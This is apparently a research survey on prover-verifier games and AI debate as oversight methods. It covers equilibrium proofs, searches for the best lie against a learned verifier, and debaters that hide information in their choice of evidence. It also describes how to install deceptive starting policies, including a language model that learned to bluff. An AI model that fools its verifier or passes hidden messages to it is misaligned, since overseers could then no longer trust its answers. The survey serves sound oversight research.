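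The near-perfect scores for adversarial training are a best case. The verifier's robustness fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, chosen by how well it resisted the attacks. They also admit that their search may have missed some false proofs, because it improves a message in small steps and can stop at a local optimum.

A more thorough search looks possible in this design. The message affects the verifier only through the positions of the four windows, and the linear classifier adds up their separate contributions. Thirty-two numbers should be enough to move the windows independently. A program could then try a fine grid of positions for each window in turn, combine the best position for each, and come very close to the best possible lie.

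### A protocol for comparing two graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. For example, a path with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 and a star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4 both have four vertices and three edges. They are not isomorphic, because only the star has a vertex with three neighbours.

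A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic gives the relabelling as the certificate, and the verifier checks that every edge maps to an edge. For the path and the star, there are only 24 relabellings. The best of these maps two of the path's three edges to edges of the star, so a verifier that checked one random edge would accept this lie two times in three, while one that checked all three would always reject it. Graphs with ten vertices have about 3.6 million relabellings, still few enough for a program to try them all.

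Proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is harder, because the prover cannot point to any one relabelling. The classical solution uses questions:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this for *k* rounds, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

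Suppose the verifier picks the star and sends the edges 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4. An honest prover sees that vertex 3 has three neighbours and answers "star". It can do this every time because the two graphs are different. Now suppose the prover is lying, and both graphs are paths with different labels. A shuffled path is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess as long as the verifier's choice stays secret. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 3% for five rounds and one in 1,024 for ten.

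This protocol would suit a recovery test because the experimenter can set the expected reward for lying by choosing the number of rounds. If acceptance earns 1, an honest claim of difference always earns 1, while the best lie earns 0.5 on average with one round and about 0.001 with ten. An experimenter could start a prover with the same habit of lying in the one-round and ten-round versions and measure how much the higher reward for lying slows its recovery in the one-round version.

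### What networks learned on graphs

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained provers and verifiers on a related task, in which the prover tries to get the verifier to accept that two graphs are isomorphic. The players learn what to ask and answer instead of following the classical protocol, and they communicate by picking out vertices. The dataset has 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 vertices, and half of the pairs are isomorphic.

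The experimenters limited the verifier by giving its graph network two layers, compared with five for the prover. Each layer can carry out roughly one round of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. The test gives every vertex the same label, then in each round updates each label using the labels of the neighbouring vertices. If the two graphs end up with different collections of labels, they are not isomorphic. The path and the star differ after one round, since their vertices have different numbers of neighbours.

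In the dataset, 10% of the non-isomorphic pairs need one round, 20% need two, and the rest need more. A two-layer verifier working alone could therefore recognise only about 30% of the non-isomorphic pairs. If it rejected those and accepted everything else, it would be right on about 65% of the whole dataset, assuming the rest of its network added no power to separate graphs. This estimate of how well the verifier can do without help is a useful feature of the task.

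The main comparison was between four protocols:

| Protocol | Who communicates | Result for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | One prover sends one message | No improvement |
| Debate | Two opposed provers | No improvement |
| Interactive proof | One prover answers the verifier's questions over several rounds | Near-perfect on valid instances |
| Interactive proof with two provers | Two provers on the same side, unable to talk to each other | No improvement |

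Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, which has an easy solution when the verifier can question a single prover. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph, and the prover names a similar vertex in the other. If the prover can do so, the graphs are probably isomorphic. A prover that speaks only once cannot respond to a random question, and the method was harder to learn with several provers. A single message could prove isomorphism by giving a full relabelling, but the messages in this experiment were too small for that. Debate's failure is also specific to this setting, since every protocol gave the verifier some help in their separate experiment on checking computer code.

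Verifier size also mattered in the interactive proof. The experimenters varied the verifier's width and number of layers, and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. Large verifiers could solve the task and small ones could not. The trained prover most helped medium-sized verifiers, which failed on their own but had enough capacity to learn to use its answers. In the other three protocols, adding layers to the verifier's graph network made little difference.

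Accuracy with the interactive proof also jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs. A recovery experiment could therefore fail because its verifier is too small or it has too few graphs, rather than because of deception. Training a non-deceptive prover in the same setting would show whether success is possible there.

The learned method is weaker than the classical protocol because two vertices can be similar without matching. Suppose a verifier compares only numbers of neighbours, and the prover falsely claims that the path and the star are isomorphic. If the verifier asks about an end of the path, the prover can name an outer vertex of the star, since both have one neighbour. If it asks about a middle vertex, which has two neighbours, no vertex of the star passes the comparison. The lie therefore goes undetected with probability one half on each question about the path.

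For other pairs, counting neighbours would never expose the lie, however many questions the verifier asked. For example, every vertex has exactly two neighbours both in a ring of six vertices and in two separate triangles. The Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot distinguish that pair either. A trained verifier may use more information than neighbour counts, but high accuracy against the prover it trained with does not show how well it would do against the best possible liar. If the verifier is frozen, a program could test this by searching all possible exchanges. If each message names one of 11 vertices, three questions and three answers allow about 1.8 million exchanges, few enough to search for every pair in a small test set.

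### Greatest common divisors

Arithmetic certificates can be checked exactly. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers (the largest number that divides both) and to prove its answer. They wrote the verifier by hand instead of training it, so it has no learned weaknesses for a prover to exploit.

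The certificate consists of two more whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. Given inputs *a* and *b*, a claimed divisor *y* and coefficients *u* and *v*, the verifier accepts if

*y* = *ua* + *vb*, and *y* divides both *a* and *b*.

The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. The prover can send the coefficients 1 and −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53.

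If the prover claims 51, the claim fails because 51 does not divide 212. A better liar might choose a number that passes one of the two checks. It could claim 106 with the coefficients 2 and −2, since 424 − 318 = 106, but 106 does not divide 159. Or it could claim 1, which divides both inputs, but no integer coefficients make 212*u* + 159*v* equal to 1, because both inputs are multiples of 53 and so is every such sum.

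The same reasoning rules out every lie. Any positive *y* that passes the first check is a multiple of the greatest common divisor, and any *y* that passes the second is no larger than it, so only the true answer passes both. The best lie therefore earns exactly zero on every input, and there is no need to search for it.

Amit and colleagues used a model with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on numbers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs after several kinds of training.

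| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating valid proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model almost always gave the right answer but often failed to prove it, because finding the coefficients is harder than finding the divisor. The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, but the proof needs coefficients such as −11 and 13, which satisfy 46 × (−11) + 39 × 13 = 1. Showing the model some intermediate steps of the calculation closed most of the gap between right answers and valid proofs.

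Only the third row involves learning from the verifier's decisions, as a recovery experiment would. In this stage the model attempts a proof, and the training rule strengthens whatever it did if the verifier accepts. The paper gives two figures for the result, 78.3% and 79.3%, and two for the share of proofs accepted at the start of this stage, 40% and 48%. The improvement was large on any of these figures, but it was slow. The single run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor.

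That run began with a model that already proved a large share of its answers. Amit and colleagues explain that this was necessary because a rejected proof leads to no update. They suggest using imitation to get a workable start, but a recovery experiment cannot do that. The 96% in the last row was also reached by imitation, so it shows what the network can represent but is not evidence of recovery.

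The theory has a similar gap. The honest solution is exact in this task, but no theorem guarantees that reward training will find it, even from an ordinary start. Amit and colleagues prove that imitation converges to a model that proves its answers, but under simplifying assumptions that neural networks generally do not meet. For learning from the verifier, they prove that each update points in the right direction on average and leave convergence to future work.

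A deceptive prover in this task could start by claiming false divisors or by giving the true divisor with useless coefficients. The verifier rejects both, so a prover that switches from a false answer to an unproved true one gains nothing. To earn its first reward, it has to get the answer and the coefficients right in the same attempt. If it gave the true answer once in 1,000 attempts and could prove 60% of those, its starting honesty *p*<sub>0</sub> would be 0.0006.

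### Choosing a task

The divisor task's exact check also limits what it can test, because the prover only has to abandon a habit of lying that never earns a reward. A real overseer will sometimes accept a false answer, which gives the prover less reason to change. An experimenter could reproduce this by making the verifier skip the divisibility check in, say, 30% of games. The false claim of 106 would then earn 0.3 on average while the truth still earned 1, so honesty would remain the best policy and the lie's expected reward would still be known exactly.

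With that change, the divisor task seems the best place to start. The prover chooses its own answer, so it can be honest on every input, and the experimenter can work out the best lie without attacking a neural network. FindThePlus is better for studying a verifier that learns, provided the experimenter first searches thoroughly for lies. The graph task is useful for varying the gap in ability between the players, though its learned protocol needs the same scrutiny.

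The table compares these tasks with the image debates. "Exact" means that a proof or a complete search identifies the best play.

| Task | Honest message | Best lie | Equilibrium | Does the prover learn? | How the prover started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit debate (2018) | Pixels that favour the true digit | Pixels that favour a false digit, often an 8 or a 9 | Approximate, from a sampled search | No | No parameters to set |
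| Image-cell debate (2026) | Cells that favour the true class | A false class and the cells that best support it | Exact with a frozen judge, approximate with a trained one | No | No parameters to set |
| FindThePlus | Position of the blue plus | The patch that looks most like a blue plus | Exact in theory, approximate in the trained networks | Yes | 100 steps of training to classify the pictures, to about 80% accuracy |
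| Graph isomorphism, learned questions | The matching vertex in the other graph | A vertex that looks similar but does not match | Approximate | Yes | No pretraining described |
| Greatest common divisor | The true divisor with valid coefficients | None that succeeds | Exact | Yes | From scratch, then imitation of valid proofs before any reward training |

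## Proving that honesty is the equilibrium

In the divisor task, no false claim has a valid proof, so honesty is the prover's best strategy against a verifier that checks proofs properly. If the verifier is also learning, the players might settle on other strategies, with the prover proving nothing and the verifier accepting nothing, for example. Before training, an experimenter should know whether honesty is an equilibrium, whether that depends on who chooses a strategy first, and which other equilibria the game has. Anil and colleagues worked through these questions in a game small enough to solve by hand.

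### The binary erasure channel

The game takes its name from communication theory, where a binary erasure channel either delivers a bit correctly or erases it. In the game, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prover sees the input and may send either its true value or a blank. The verifier sees only this message and guesses the input. The prover wants the verifier to guess 1 every time, so a guess of 1 counts as accepting.

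Only one input allows the message "1", so that message is a certificate of the input. The prover can withhold the truth but cannot fake it, much as in the picture game with the red cross.

The verifier's strategy is three acceptance rates, one for each message. Anil and colleagues give each player a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to the answer that player wants. The verifier then does best when its acceptance rate for a message equals the share of those messages that come from input 1. For example, if three quarters of the blanks come from input 1, it should accept 75% of blanks. On each input, the prover does best by sending whichever permitted message the verifier accepts most often. These two rules are enough to find every equilibrium.

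Suppose the prover always sends "1" on input 1. Every other message must then come from input 0, so the verifier should accept "1" and reject the rest. The prover cannot gain by changing its strategy, because the verifier already accepts its message on input 1 and rejects every message it is permitted to send on input 0. These two strategies therefore form the honest equilibrium.

The verifier rejects both "0" and the blank, so it does not matter which one the prover sends on input 0. The honest equilibrium is therefore a family of equilibria that differ only in those rejected messages. If the prover always sends "0" on input 0, the verifier never receives a blank, but its strategy must still reject blanks, because otherwise the prover would switch to sending them.

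Now suppose the prover always sends the blank. Half the blanks come from each input, so the verifier accepts half of them. It never receives "0" or "1", so its acceptance rates for those messages do not affect its loss. If neither rate is above one half, the prover gains nothing by sending either message. Neither player can then improve alone, so this is an equilibrium, called the pooling equilibrium, in which the verifier does no better than a coin toss.

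The game has no other equilibria. If the prover ever sends "1", the verifier's best response is to accept it every time, so the prover will send it on every input 1. Blanks could be accepted as often only if they came solely from input 1, and then the prover would start sending them on input 0 too. If the prover never sends "1", every input 1 produces a blank, so the verifier accepts at least half the blanks. The verifier would reject any "0", so the prover sends blanks on input 0 as well.

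A deceptive start can fall into this trap. If a prover has learned to withhold the certificate and a verifier has adapted to it, the verifier may be no more likely to accept "1" than a blank, and the prover then has no reason to change. In theory, if the prover sent "1" even once in a million games, the verifier's best response would be to accept it, since only input 1 could have produced it. But a verifier that learns from examples has to see the message before it can learn what it means.

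### Nash, Stackelberg and dominant strategies

Researchers use three different kinds of equilibrium when they claim that a game favours honesty:

- A Nash equilibrium is the kind in the four-cell game, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy.
- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) plays a best response to it. The leader chooses with that response in mind.
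- In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each player's strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does.

The honest and pooling equilibria of the erasure channel are both Nash equilibria, but only the honest one remains if the verifier commits to a strategy first. The verifier can announce that it will accept only "1". The prover's best response is then to send "1" whenever the input is 1, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The verifier would never choose the pooling strategy, because it would have to guess.

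If the prover commits first, it withholds. Whatever it does, the verifier's acceptance rates average one half across all inputs, because half the inputs are 1. The prover's logarithmic loss is lower on average when the rate is constant than when it varies, and the prover can keep the rate constant by always sending blanks. With logarithms to base 2, a rate of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half gives an average loss of 1.74, while a constant rate of 0.5 gives a loss of 1. This result depends on the form of the loss. A prover whose payoff was the acceptance rate itself would average one half either way, so it would be indifferent.

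Honesty is not a dominant strategy for this prover. If a verifier accepted blanks more often than "1", the prover would do better to send a blank, even on input 1.

The trap can remain even when honesty is a dominant strategy. In the four-cell picture game, showing the cross never earns the prover less than hiding it, and checking never earns the verifier less than ignoring the prover. Honesty is therefore dominant for both players, yet hiding and ignoring still form an equilibrium because each player's options tie there. To remove the trap, the honest move must earn strictly more than the alternative.

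### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues extended the analysis to any yes-or-no question for which a complete and sound protocol exists. In their setup, a strategy is a full set of network weights, and the order of play includes when the players learn the question, which gives eight possible orders. For each order, they asked whether a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is such a protocol.

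| Order of events | Is a complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | Coordination |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flooding |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
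| Question, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three of the eight orders, and in only two of those are they the only equilibria.

The coordination failure is the pooling equilibrium again. Flooding happens when the prover commits first and gives the verifier no usable information, as in the erasure channel.

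The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the question before it chooses its weights. If the input is 1, it can always accept and be right without reading the message. An experimenter could cause this failure by fitting a separate verifier to each labelled example. The verifier has an incentive to learn to check the message only if it must commit to one rule for all the questions.

In the two successful orders, suppose the verifier, who leads, uses a rule that is not complete and sound. Then on some question, either no prover can get the true answer accepted or some prover can get a false one accepted, so the verifier has a positive loss. By assumption, the verifier could instead commit to a complete and sound rule. The prover would then respond with correct proofs, and the loss would fall to zero. The original rule therefore could not have been the verifier's best choice.

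In practice, Anil and colleagues trained for a Nash equilibrium, because calculating how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. The two attacks they used in FindThePlus also test whether the result is a verifier-first equilibrium. Training the prover further covers the case where the question comes last, and adjusting the message separately for each question covers the case where the prover already knows the question. On a 16-message version of the erasure channel, the adversarially trained verifier made no errors against either attack.

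### Average and worst-case performance

The correspondence between equilibria and good protocols depends on restrictions that Anil and colleagues place on the players. The prover's message must be a fixed function of the question, and the verifier can randomise only by mixing fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the correspondence can fail without these restrictions, even if the verifier leads. For some decision problems with a valid protocol, being an equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Their definition of validity allows some errors, but the limit on errors must hold for every question.

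An average over questions can hide a violation of that limit. Suppose a verifier has two rules available. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every question. The other is always right on 99 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the last. The first rule is valid, but a verifier that minimises its average error rate will choose the second, which errs 1% of the time on average, even though a prover can cheat it every time on the hundredth question.

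Hammond and Adam-Day restore the correspondence by scoring the players on their worst question. In their revised game, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. They acknowledge that such an equilibrium is hard to find, because training normally minimises an average and does not let one player commit first. They suggest, among other things, adding an adversary that picks the hardest questions, but they did not use one in their experiments.

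The erasure channel avoids the problem because its honest protocol makes no mistakes on either input. In other small tasks, an experimenter can calculate the verifier's error rate on every question and report the highest along with the average. The highest rate would also reveal a prover that has become honest on common questions but still lies on rare ones.

### Guarantees for debate

Debate theory must account for arguments that are too long for a judge to check in full. A debater, usually called Alice, supports her answer by splitting the question into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the judge can settle what remains.

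A dishonest Alice can split the question so that nobody can find the false claim. Suppose she says a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that she is wrong, but finding the factors may be infeasible. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she has lied somewhere, but neither knows where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

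In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true, so he can say that each range has about a 1% chance of containing a factor. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was. Since she does not know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only one percentage point.

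The guarantee applies to Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads, because Bob builds his winning strategy from hers. In the erasure channel, a prover that committed first chose to reveal nothing. The payoffs are different here, and Bob can hold Alice's expected payoff close to a fixed amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she cannot gain by being uninformative.

The theorem also requires that Alice can answer all her smaller claims, and that her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. A number ρ measures that effect, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If an argument has *d* levels, and both requirements hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium. The equilibrium can be approximate, as long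 as each player could gain less than ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by changing strategy.

These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if the requirements fail on no more than one question in 25,600 and a player's possible gain is below 0.00004, when payoffs for the whole debate lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a debater could still lie consistently on a small group of them.

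The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice states an answer to each smaller claim. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. If it is not, he picks a claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

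Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her conclusion because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random from the 66. The protocol forbids more delicate arguments, such as a claim of only 50 supporting papers, where a single false one could overturn the majority and Bob's chance of finding it might be one in 50.

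The measure of delicacy is called fractional block sensitivity and is again written ρ. It is about 4 in the example with 66 papers. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the lie down each level, so he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64.

An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer the smaller claims and find an argument below the sensitivity limit, and if the judge is always right. No strategy can do better, so honesty is dominant for her on each question. Li and colleagues call honesty dominant for Bob as well, but for him this is only approximately true, after many repetitions. In a single debate, a Bob who went straight to the false claim would beat a given liar more often than a Bob who picked at random.

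The protocol also rules out dishonest equilibria under the same conditions. Alice can guarantee a win by being honest, so she must win every debate at any equilibrium. If she were answering falsely, Bob could win some debates by switching to the prescribed random choice, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. However, his gain from switching might be only 1/64, so training that stops slightly short of equilibrium could still leave Alice answering falsely.

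Li and colleagues write that training for dominant-strategy equilibria is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria. This is plausible, because a player with a dominant strategy does not have to keep adapting to its opponent, but they only argue for it and ran no training experiment. In the example, a liar may win 63 debates out of 64, so an honest debater's advantage would be hard to notice in a small batch. Running each debate 191 times, and counting Alice as the loser if Bob catches her once, would raise the chance of catching her to 95%.

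They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside, needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Under that condition, the number cannot be reduced much. The weak signal is therefore partly inherent in the problem, and different debate rules would not remove it.

### Correct answers with something hidden in them

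A proof that honesty is an equilibrium usually concerns the final answer, but a debater may have many ways to support a true answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives counterexamples to the idea that a correct verdict makes the whole interaction safe. Honesty is still an equilibrium in these cases, but the debater uses its choice of evidence to communicate something else. For instance, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

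Their simplest example is a search for any marked entry in a list with two halves. In one case the left half contains three quarters of the marked entries, and in the other the right half does. A program tries entries at random until it finds a marked one. It always returns a correct answer, and it takes equally long on average in both cases. But the answer comes from the right half a quarter of the time in the first case and three quarters of the time in the second, so the answer reveals something about where the marked entries are. A program that already knows which case it is in can strengthen this signal by searching one half more often, without returning a wrong answer.

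Holland and colleagues then apply the idea to a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the other can challenge a bad report. The first debater also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, and shifts every report slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. If the shift is small enough, the first debater's chance of winning barely changes, but the leaked information builds up over the debate.

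The effect may be very slow. Even for the least sensitive computations in the theorem, the shift that leaves the result almost unchanged must be below 1/2,400. The leak grows with the square of the shift, so the proof guarantees a large leak only over millions of steps. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a steady drift across many reports. An honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one with a large enough steady shift wins less than 1% of the time. The verifier has to examine more than 256 steps at once to catch shifts that were previously safe. All these results are theoretical.

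The erasure channel allows the same kind of hidden message. On input 0, the verifier rejects everything the prover is allowed to send. In the version with 16 messages, the prover can choose among 15, so it can send nearly four bits of unrelated information without reducing its reward. If a deceptive start included a habit of sending hidden messages, the game's rewards would give the prover no reason to stop. An experimenter should decide in advance whether recovery means only giving true answers or also giving up such habits, since an equilibrium proof may cover only the answers.

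### Checking a game before training

An experimenter can check a small game in the following way:

1. List every strategy for each player and calculate the payoffs for each pair, using the exact rewards planned for training.
2. Find each player's best responses. Mark every pair in which both players are already playing one.
3. Sort these equilibria by whether the prover supports the true answer and whether the verifier is right. Note any choices that make no difference to the payoffs.
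4. Repeat the calculation with the verifier committing first, and see which equilibria remain.
5. Calculate the payoff gap: what the honest move earns minus what the best lie or omission earns against the same verifier.

With one blank message, the erasure channel has four deterministic prover strategies and eight deterministic verifier strategies. If the prover earns 1 for each acceptance and the verifier earns 1 for each correct guess, checking all 32 pairs shows that seven are equilibria.

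| Prover | Verifier | Number of equilibria | Prover's average | Verifier's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends "1" on input 1, and "0" or a blank on input 0 | Accepts only "1" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always sends a blank | Rejects everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always sends a blank | Accepts blanks, with any response to "0" and "1" | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last four equilibria do not exist under the logarithmic loss, which makes the verifier accept exactly half the blanks. They also depend on the inputs being balanced. If only 40% of the inputs were 1, the verifier would earn more by rejecting blanks, and only three equilibria would remain. A result proved for one loss and mix of inputs may therefore not hold if an experimenter trains with a different loss or mix.

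The enumeration also misses randomized strategies, including the verifier that accepts half the blanks. Testing a grid of acceptance rates would find them. In a larger game, the experimenter may have to search for best responses instead of listing every strategy, and the search may miss the best lie.

The payoff gap on input 1 is the acceptance rate for "1" minus the rate for the blank. It is 1 at the honest equilibrium and zero or negative at the pooling equilibrium. If a verifier trained alongside a withholding prover accepts 30% of "1" messages and 50% of blanks, the gap is −0.2 and the rewards push the prover further from honesty. The experimenter should therefore measure the gap against the verifier present when training starts, as well as the one in the equilibrium proof.

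The gap also shows how precise the training has to be. In a simple recursive debate with 99 claims at each of three levels, a Bob who picks claims at random may catch a liar once in 970,299 debates. With the same number of claims and levels, Li and colleagues can guarantee a catch rate of about 1 in 64 if the sensitivity is 4. Honesty is the best policy under both rules, but a learner would need thousands of times more debates to discover this under the simple recursive rules.

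## Building the deceptive starting policy

After showing that a game rewards honesty, the experimenter builds a prover that starts out dishonest. Two provers can lie equally often and still differ in how easily training changes them. The experimenter therefore has to choose what kind of lie to use, how to install it, how rare to make honesty at the start, and which players to corrupt.

### The kind of lie

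The simplest lie is to withhold the proof, as when the prover in the picture game sends a blank even though it sees a cross. This involves one wrong move, so a single number, the starting honesty *p*<sub>0</sub>, describes how bad the start is. It is a good first experiment, but the verifier never faces misleading evidence.

A debater can also support a false answer with true evidence selected to mislead, such as the pixels that make a 5 look like an 8. Irving and colleagues argue that debate works only if the revealed evidence cannot be false, so this is the kind of lie an honest debater has to defeat. A policy that lies this way takes more work to build, because a program must compute the most misleading selection for each image. The experimenter also has to leave out the images on which lying is the best play.

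Finally, the prover can forge a certificate, for example by claiming a false divisor with made-up coefficients. This is a hard test only if the verifier sometimes skips a check, so that the prover is sometimes rewarded for lying.

### Installing it

In a very small policy, the experimenter can set the probability of lying by hand. Most learned policies give each move a score and use softmax to convert the scores to probabilities. With two moves, for the honest move to start with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, the lie's score must be higher by ln((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>). This gap is 2.2 for a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.1, 4.6 for 0.01 and 9.2 for 0.0001. The method is exact, but training can undo the lie by changing one number, which may be much easier than changing behavior that depends on weights throughout a network.

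A second method is to compute the best liar's moves and train a network to imitate them. If 1% of the examples are honest, a network that fits them well will be honest about 1% of the time. Imitation works for complicated lies but gives less control over their strength.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, used this method in a cooperative game about beer reviews. A generator selects a few words from a review, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Before the game, they trained the generator to select the first word in reviews of one class and leave it out in the other. The predictor could then identify the class without seeing any relevant words. They wanted codes of several strengths, but the generator learned so quickly that they could only stop training near each target accuracy and report the actual value.

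The third method is to reward the prover for lying to a gullible verifier. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did something similar with a small language model that had to decide whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model earned a reward *r* for saying "no" with a certificate that a checker accepted, and a reward *b* for saying "yes" without any valid proof. When the right answer was "no", bluffing with "yes" always earned *b*.

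About 77% of the model's certificates were valid before this training. With *r* only 4% larger than *b*, an honest attempt earned on average 0.77 × 1.04, or about 80%, of what a bluff earned. In all three runs at this setting, the model went from almost always giving the honest verdict to giving it at most 3% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov wanted to predict such collapses, but the same training setup could produce a deceptive starting policy for a later experiment.

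These methods can produce the same behaviour with different parameters. A new network that learns to imitate a prover sending only blanks never needs to look for the cross, but a prover that could find the cross before it learned to hide it may keep that ability. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by fitting a simple classifier to their model's internal activations before the reward training. In ten collapsed models, the answers no longer distinguished "yes" puzzles from "no" puzzles, but the same classifier still ranked a "yes" puzzle above a "no" puzzle 92% to 99% of the time.

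Earlier training can also affect what a network learns next. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers on random labels, then retrained them on the true ones. One network reached 100% accuracy on its training images with or without the random-label training. On new images, it scored 84.8% from an ordinary random start but only 56.0% after training on random labels. Basic training moved its parameters only about a fifth as far from the random-label start as from the ordinary one.

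Altering the training images at random and penalising large parameters removed almost all of the damage, and the two starts scored 94.7% and 94.2%. A recovery experiment should therefore keep these settings the same for every start. Otherwise, a recovery produced by the training method may be mistaken for an effect of the game.

### How rare honesty is at the start

The starting policy's honesty determines how often the honest move, which training is supposed to reward, occurs during training. Suppose each training batch contains 800 pictures with a cross. The last column gives the initial slope, which is how fast the average reward rises as the honest move's score increases, when honesty earns 1 and the lie earns 0.

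| *p*<sub>0</sub> | Honest moves per batch, on average | Batches with no honest move | Initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | Almost none | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | All | 0 |

For a softmax policy, the slope is *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) times the payoff gap. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the same factor for their training method. When *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.0001, the slope is about 900 times weaker than at 0.1, but it still points towards honesty. When *p*<sub>0</sub> is exactly 0, the slope is also 0, so more training does not help.

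Anil and colleagues' convergence theorem for the erasure channel can obscure this difference. The proof treats the probability of sending "1" as the parameter and assumes that the verifier adapts first. The slope is then about 0.7 for any small *p*<sub>0</sub>, because it lacks the factor of *p*<sub>0</sub> that a softmax policy introduces. The proof still requires *p*<sub>0</sub> to be above 0.

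An experiment that starts at exactly 0 therefore tests whether anything other than the reward can bring the honest move back. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes a similar case in image classification. A network started at a solution that fitted every training image but scored only 48% on new ones. Ordinary training would have left it there because, with no errors to correct, both the gradient and its random variation were zero. Adding random errors to the labels let the network escape and come within 1% of the usual score.

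Comparing *p*<sub>0</sub> with chance also helps. In the 16-message version of the erasure channel, a prover choosing at random on input 1 sends the certificate one time in 15, or 6.7% of the time, so a "deceptive" start with a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.1 would be more honest than a random one. With a single blank message, chance is 50%, and a start at 0.1 is clearly less honest than random.

The beer-review experiments show how much the strength of a bad start can matter. The table gives results for reviews of a beer's palate, or how it feels in the mouth. "Overlap" is an F1 score from 0 to 100 that compares the words the generator chose with those human readers marked.

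| Accuracy of the code at the start | Standard game: predictor's accuracy | Standard game: overlap | Shared network: overlap | Changed objective: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code installed | 90.0% | 65.5 | 67.0 | – |
| 62–63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 59.6 | – |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| 70–71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| 75–76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 |

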